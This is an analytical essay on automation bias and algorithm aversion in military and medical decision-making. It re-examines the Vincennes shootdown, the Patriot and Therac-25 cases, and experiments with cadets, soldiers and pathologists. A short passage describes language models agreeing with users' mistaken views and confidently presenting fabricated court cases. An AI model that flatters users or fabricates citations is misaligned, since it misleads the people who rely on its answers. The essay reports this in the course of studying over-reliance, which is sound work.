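On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not recognise the information. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeats the claim as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew "rejected this output".

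The official record contradicts them on the identification. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting an IFF code in Mode III. Airliners use that mode, but Iranian military aircraft had used it too, so the code was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove that the aircraft was one. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

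Crew members assigned the aircraft's identity. As it left the Iranian coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". Soon afterwards, the identification supervisor saw a different code on a separate IFF display, in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. Another crew member then labelled the track an F-14 on the large screen.

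Investigators concluded that the false reading probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The supervisor had aimed his IFF query at Flight 655 as it took off, but the query did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it aimed near the runway for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the military aircraft's signal to the ship. The main Aegis computer never recorded a Mode II code for Flight 655. If this reconstruction is right, the crew's first serious mistake was to believe a machine's reading that belonged to another aircraft, which is closer to over-reliance than to aversion.

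The altitude reports are better evidence for the brief's account. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while his console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain without checking his own console. He later told investigators that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

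Aegis gave no advice about what the aircraft was, so the captain, William Rogers, had none to reject. The system's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and Rogers had his display set to the Iranian gunboats he was fighting. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the aircraft. Nothing in the investigation shows that he saw the correct altitude and dismissed it.

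In note 67, Kahn and colleagues mention other explanations from later Navy research: the design of the interface, how people framed the situation, and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. These explanations fit the record better. The crew had heard warnings of an attack around the July 4 holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer, convinced that he was tracking a fighter, had unconsciously distorted the data to match. Another sailor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

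One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, partly because of the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it had settled the decision. Crowe also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because they would still have assumed the aircraft was an enemy. If he was right, that assumption was more dangerous than either mistake. Both men were judging their own country's forces, so their opinions deserve less weight than the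 data tapes.

### Can the comparison isolate the organisation?

The Patriot and Aegis accidents can't show which service's approach is safer. Both services had fatal accidents, and nobody has published how many chances each had to make such an error. A fair test of organisational rules would also put the same system in similar situations under different rules. Patriot and Aegis had different missions, and their accidents happened 15 years apart. The Patriot battery was watching for missiles, while the Aegis ship was in a gun battle.

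The evidence for the Navy's scepticism is also thin. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual may reflect lessons from it. The manual does warn that IFF equipment can fail, but it also tells crews that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy", an instruction that would not have protected Flight 655.

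The frigate USS Sides is a better comparison because it belonged to the same Navy and tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. It did not have Aegis. Some of its crew thought the aircraft was civilian, and its captain judged that it was not a threat. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. The Navy's rules cannot explain why the two crews reached different conclusions, but their workload and position might.

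Organisation did matter on the Vincennes, but in a more ordinary way than the brief suggests. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a post with wider duties, including radio reports, and a less experienced officer took over the ship's own air-defence desk. Crist thought this had removed a double check. The investigators' proposed remedies included two design changes: putting altitude on the large screen and making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft.

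In December 2024, a month after the brief appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Navy's preference for human decisions evidently does not rule out such errors. Classifying this one as over-reliance or distrust would require the same evidence as for the Vincennes, namely what the consoles displayed and who decided what the aircraft was.

### Is an approver a safeguard?

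Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in March 2026 that a person who only approves a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". He wrote that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that operators' skills decay until they can no longer really supervise. His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal.

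The Therac-25 shows how approval can become a reflex, but it is an extreme case because its messages gave operators almost nothing to judge by. Dickerson also claims that an illusion of oversight is worse than no oversight because it creates false confidence. That may be true where managers skip other precautions because a person is present, but he offers no comparison to show it. In Skitka's flight experiment, supervision by students who had perfect instruments added very little but did no harm.

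Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, accepts much of this diagnosis. She calls the human in the loop a "false comfort" and points out that direct human control is sometimes more dangerous than automation. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep hands off the stick because the computer handles the launch better. The pilot remains responsible and watches closely. Kahn trusts testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and thinks armed forces could do better than companies because they have so much control over their users.

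Patriot is an awkward case for Kahn's argument, because the Army had this control in 2003 and used it to teach crews to trust the software. The same discipline can enforce a mistaken doctrine, so Kahn's position depends on whether a military finds its mistakes in testing, before it goes to war. But Hawley says the Army had seen some of the same kinds of error in operational tests before 2003 and had not acted on them.

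Dickerson and Kahn disagree less than their language suggests, because both reject approval that is only a formality. An approver is useful to the extent that they have evidence the machine has not already used, time to consider it, and a clear idea of what the approval will do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have lacked such evidence. Rogers had very little time, and the tactical director in Iraq misunderstood his own order.

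Official standards mostly do not specify these conditions. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kahn prefers this wording to a requirement for direct control because it covers many kinds of system. Air defence units had long worked under an older requirement for "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody ever defined it clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

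International texts on military AI now mention automation bias by name. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training so that personnel understand a system's limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". A UN draft on autonomous weapons from May 2025 would have states "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin quote both passages. Neither passage sets a measurable standard for militaries to meet, such as a maximum share of planted errors that operators may let through.

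## Experiments on whether people trust AI too much or too little

Before she wrote the brief, Lauren Kahn co-authored an experiment that included some deliberately wrong advice in a military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. They collected the data in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became widespread.

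### The aircraft-identification experiment

Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with parts of the picture hidden. In about eight rounds out of nine, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The recommendation supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or not having finished it yet. Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time.

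Horowitz and Kahn compared the switching rate with each person's AI background, an index that combined a short quiz, exposure to the subject, and experience with AI tools or programming. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. They suggest that complete novices distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and knowledgeable people come closest to relying on it the right amount.

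The curve alone cannot establish this, because switching is not always an error. A person who drops a wrong answer after good advice has used the advice well, and a 25% switching rate could include any mix of good and bad changes. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1.

Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in an appendix. They looked at people who had done poorly during practice and then followed the AI's advice to change their answer, either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. In this group at least, people with more AI background used the advice better.

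Most participants were not good at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five (53%) during practice, when guessing would have scored 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Accepting wrong advice in that position is hardly a lapse of vigilance, because the person could not have caught the mistake.

### Cadets and civilians

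Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors as well as switches. They used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture always showed enough to identify the aircraft.

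| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of trials with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct advice "rejected", as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower rates are the errors divided by all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The higher rates come from a regression that uses only trials with wrong advice, which are about half the total, so they are roughly double. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. Even the higher rates understate over-reliance somewhat, because in some of those trials the wrong advice matched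 the participant's own wrong first answer.

The rejection figures have a more serious problem. According to the paper, they cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals do not fit this. Given the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets playing five easy rounds should have received AI advice about 524 times, whether or not it contradicted them, and the table's total is 516. The public's total is similarly close to the expected number. The table therefore appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, and seems to count people who kept a correct answer after correct advice as having rejected that advice.

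A rough correction can exclude the trials where the advice only confirmed a participant's own answer. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have had correct advice, and 229 of those count as rejections. Cadets scored 77% in practice. If they did as well in these rounds, the advice confirmed their answer about 200 times, leaving roughly 30 real refusals in 60 opportunities. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% in practice, gives about 300 refusals in 380 opportunities. Cadets would then have refused about half of the good advice that could have helped them, and the public about four-fifths. These estimates are loose because the practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit, but they are enough to cast doubt on the paper's finding that the two groups were equally averse.

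Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin also report that people rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. That would probably still be true if the cases were counted correctly, but it is weak evidence about attitudes to machines. Someone who changes 30% of their answers when an adviser disagrees, without looking at the aircraft again, will follow 30% of the bad advice and reject 70% of the good. Anyone who usually sticks to a first answer will therefore seem more averse to AI than biased toward it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer, and the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

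The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is a more reliable result, though its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, but the experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. The academy also selects its students, and those in the experiment volunteered for a little course credit. They were mostly men and far better at the task than the public, and a five-question practice score can adjust for that skill only crudely. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public gained experience with AI in that time. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is true, but willingness to believe an AI might depend on it.

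AI background had no detectable effect in the regression. This counts somewhat against the earlier curve, although this sample was much smaller and the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship. Cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly tended to agree. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had passed extensive testing, while the public hardly responded to that information.

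Neither aircraft experiment could detect errors of omission, because participants could revise their answers only after receiving advice.

### Soldiers who preferred human intelligence

Experiments with serving personnel more strongly support the view that under-reliance is the bigger problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision support system for choosing targets. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

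Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming, without testing it, that soldiers will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, but he also warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

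His criticism is fair, but a preference for human sources does not rule out over-reliance on AI. If officers approved 90% of strikes suggested by people and 80% of those suggested by a machine, they would clearly prefer people's suggestions but might still approve far too many of the machine's mistaken ones. A lower approval rate is not necessarily algorithm aversion either, because refusing a doubtful strike can be the right decision when civilians may die. Researchers need to know which strikes the participants should have approved to identify either error.

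People also make too little use of advice from other people. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first estimates 40%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although moving halfway would generally be reasonable if the advice was independent and well intentioned. General practitioners estimating cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way. People therefore often under-use advice, but not necessarily because it comes from an algorithm.

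### Experts who followed the AI into error

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates to consult. In each session, they had limited time for half the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but the experiment also found a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that an expert who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong estimate. Earlier studies in other medical specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

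Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. When the experts were short of time, they relied more on the AI and their final estimates were further from the truth. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency, because people do not give identical estimates two weeks apart even without advice, and nobody in the experiment repeated the task unaided. The sample is also small. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the idea that professionals mostly ignore machines. As in Skitka's flight simulator study, people did better with the aid but still accepted mistakes they could have avoided.

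People with more experience and more confidence in their own unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Similarly, in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got no practice answers right switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Expertise evidently makes people less likely to change their answers. This protects them against bad advice, but they benefit from good advice only if they can also distinguish it from bad advice.

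High stakes have a less predictable effect. The Israeli personnel were most sceptical when a strike threatened many civilians, yet in the earlier flight simulations nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. This is perhaps because people choose whichever action seems safer. An officer may think it safer to refuse the AI's target, and a pilot may think it safer to obey the alarm. If so, high stakes will sometimes increase over-reliance, particularly on systems that warn of danger.

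The effort of checking the AI's answers probably explains more. In the easier aircraft rounds, a participant could check the AI's answer by looking at three features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of scientists, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

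Checking a language model's answers can be much harder than checking an aircraft. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the answers may be partly right, and that a model can present fabrications as confidently as facts. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases generated by a language model. Searching for each case would have exposed the problem, but fluent text with citations gives readers little reason to think they need to search.

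Language models also tend to agree with their users, which creates a kind of over-reliance that the switching rate does not measure. If a doctor holds a mistaken view and the model agrees, the doctor keeps the original answer and the experimenter records no switch. Measuring this over-reliance requires comparing people who received false reassurance with people who received no advice.

The system's accuracy also matters. In a review that Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin cite, people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, which gave attentive participants plenty of reasons to become suspicious. An officer or doctor whose system is right 99 times in 100 has far fewer reasons for suspicion, and may be less alert to the rare error than these experiments suggest.

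### What the remedies do to both errors

Requiring people to decide before they see the advice is an obvious precaution against over-reliance. Both aircraft experiments required this of every participant, so neither can show how much it helps, but some participants still switched from right answers to wrong ones. The students in Skitka's simulator, who did not have to decide first, followed 65% of wrong instructions. They were also doing several tasks at once, so the order of decisions alone cannot be assumed to explain the difference from the aircraft experiments. Deciding first may also make people more reluctant to change their answers, which would lead them to reject more good advice.

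Designers can also add friction, such as an extra step before a user accepts a recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues list such steps among the features that influence reliance. The annotation experiment suggests that where designers put these steps is critical. If a hospital requires staff to justify in writing every decision to depart from the AI's advice, but not decisions to follow it, they will probably follow it more often, including when it is wrong.

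Explanations can help people evaluate an AI's advice, but they can also increase misplaced trust. In the Israeli study, more detailed information closed the gap between approval of the AI's targets and approval of those from human officers, and the researchers report that participants evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully. But the gap closed because people became more willing to accept the AI's advice, which would help when the advice was sound and be dangerous when it was not. Drawing on the review by Conti and Romeo, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Conti and Romeo favour designs that make users check the output independently.

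The cadets clearly relied more on the adviser they believed to be well tested than on the other. In principle, telling people how thoroughly a system has been tested could reduce both excessive and insufficient trust. The experiment could not show that it did, because the advice was random in both cases, so the descriptions were unrelated to its accuracy.

The evidence on accountability is still limited to the mixed results from the flight simulators. Training has a better record, since teaching students about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from broader military education. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice, but that conclusion depends on the doubtful rejection count. A direct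 test would randomly assign cadets to take the AI course before or after the aircraft task, then count how often each group gave up a correct first answer to follow wrong advice and how often it kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice.
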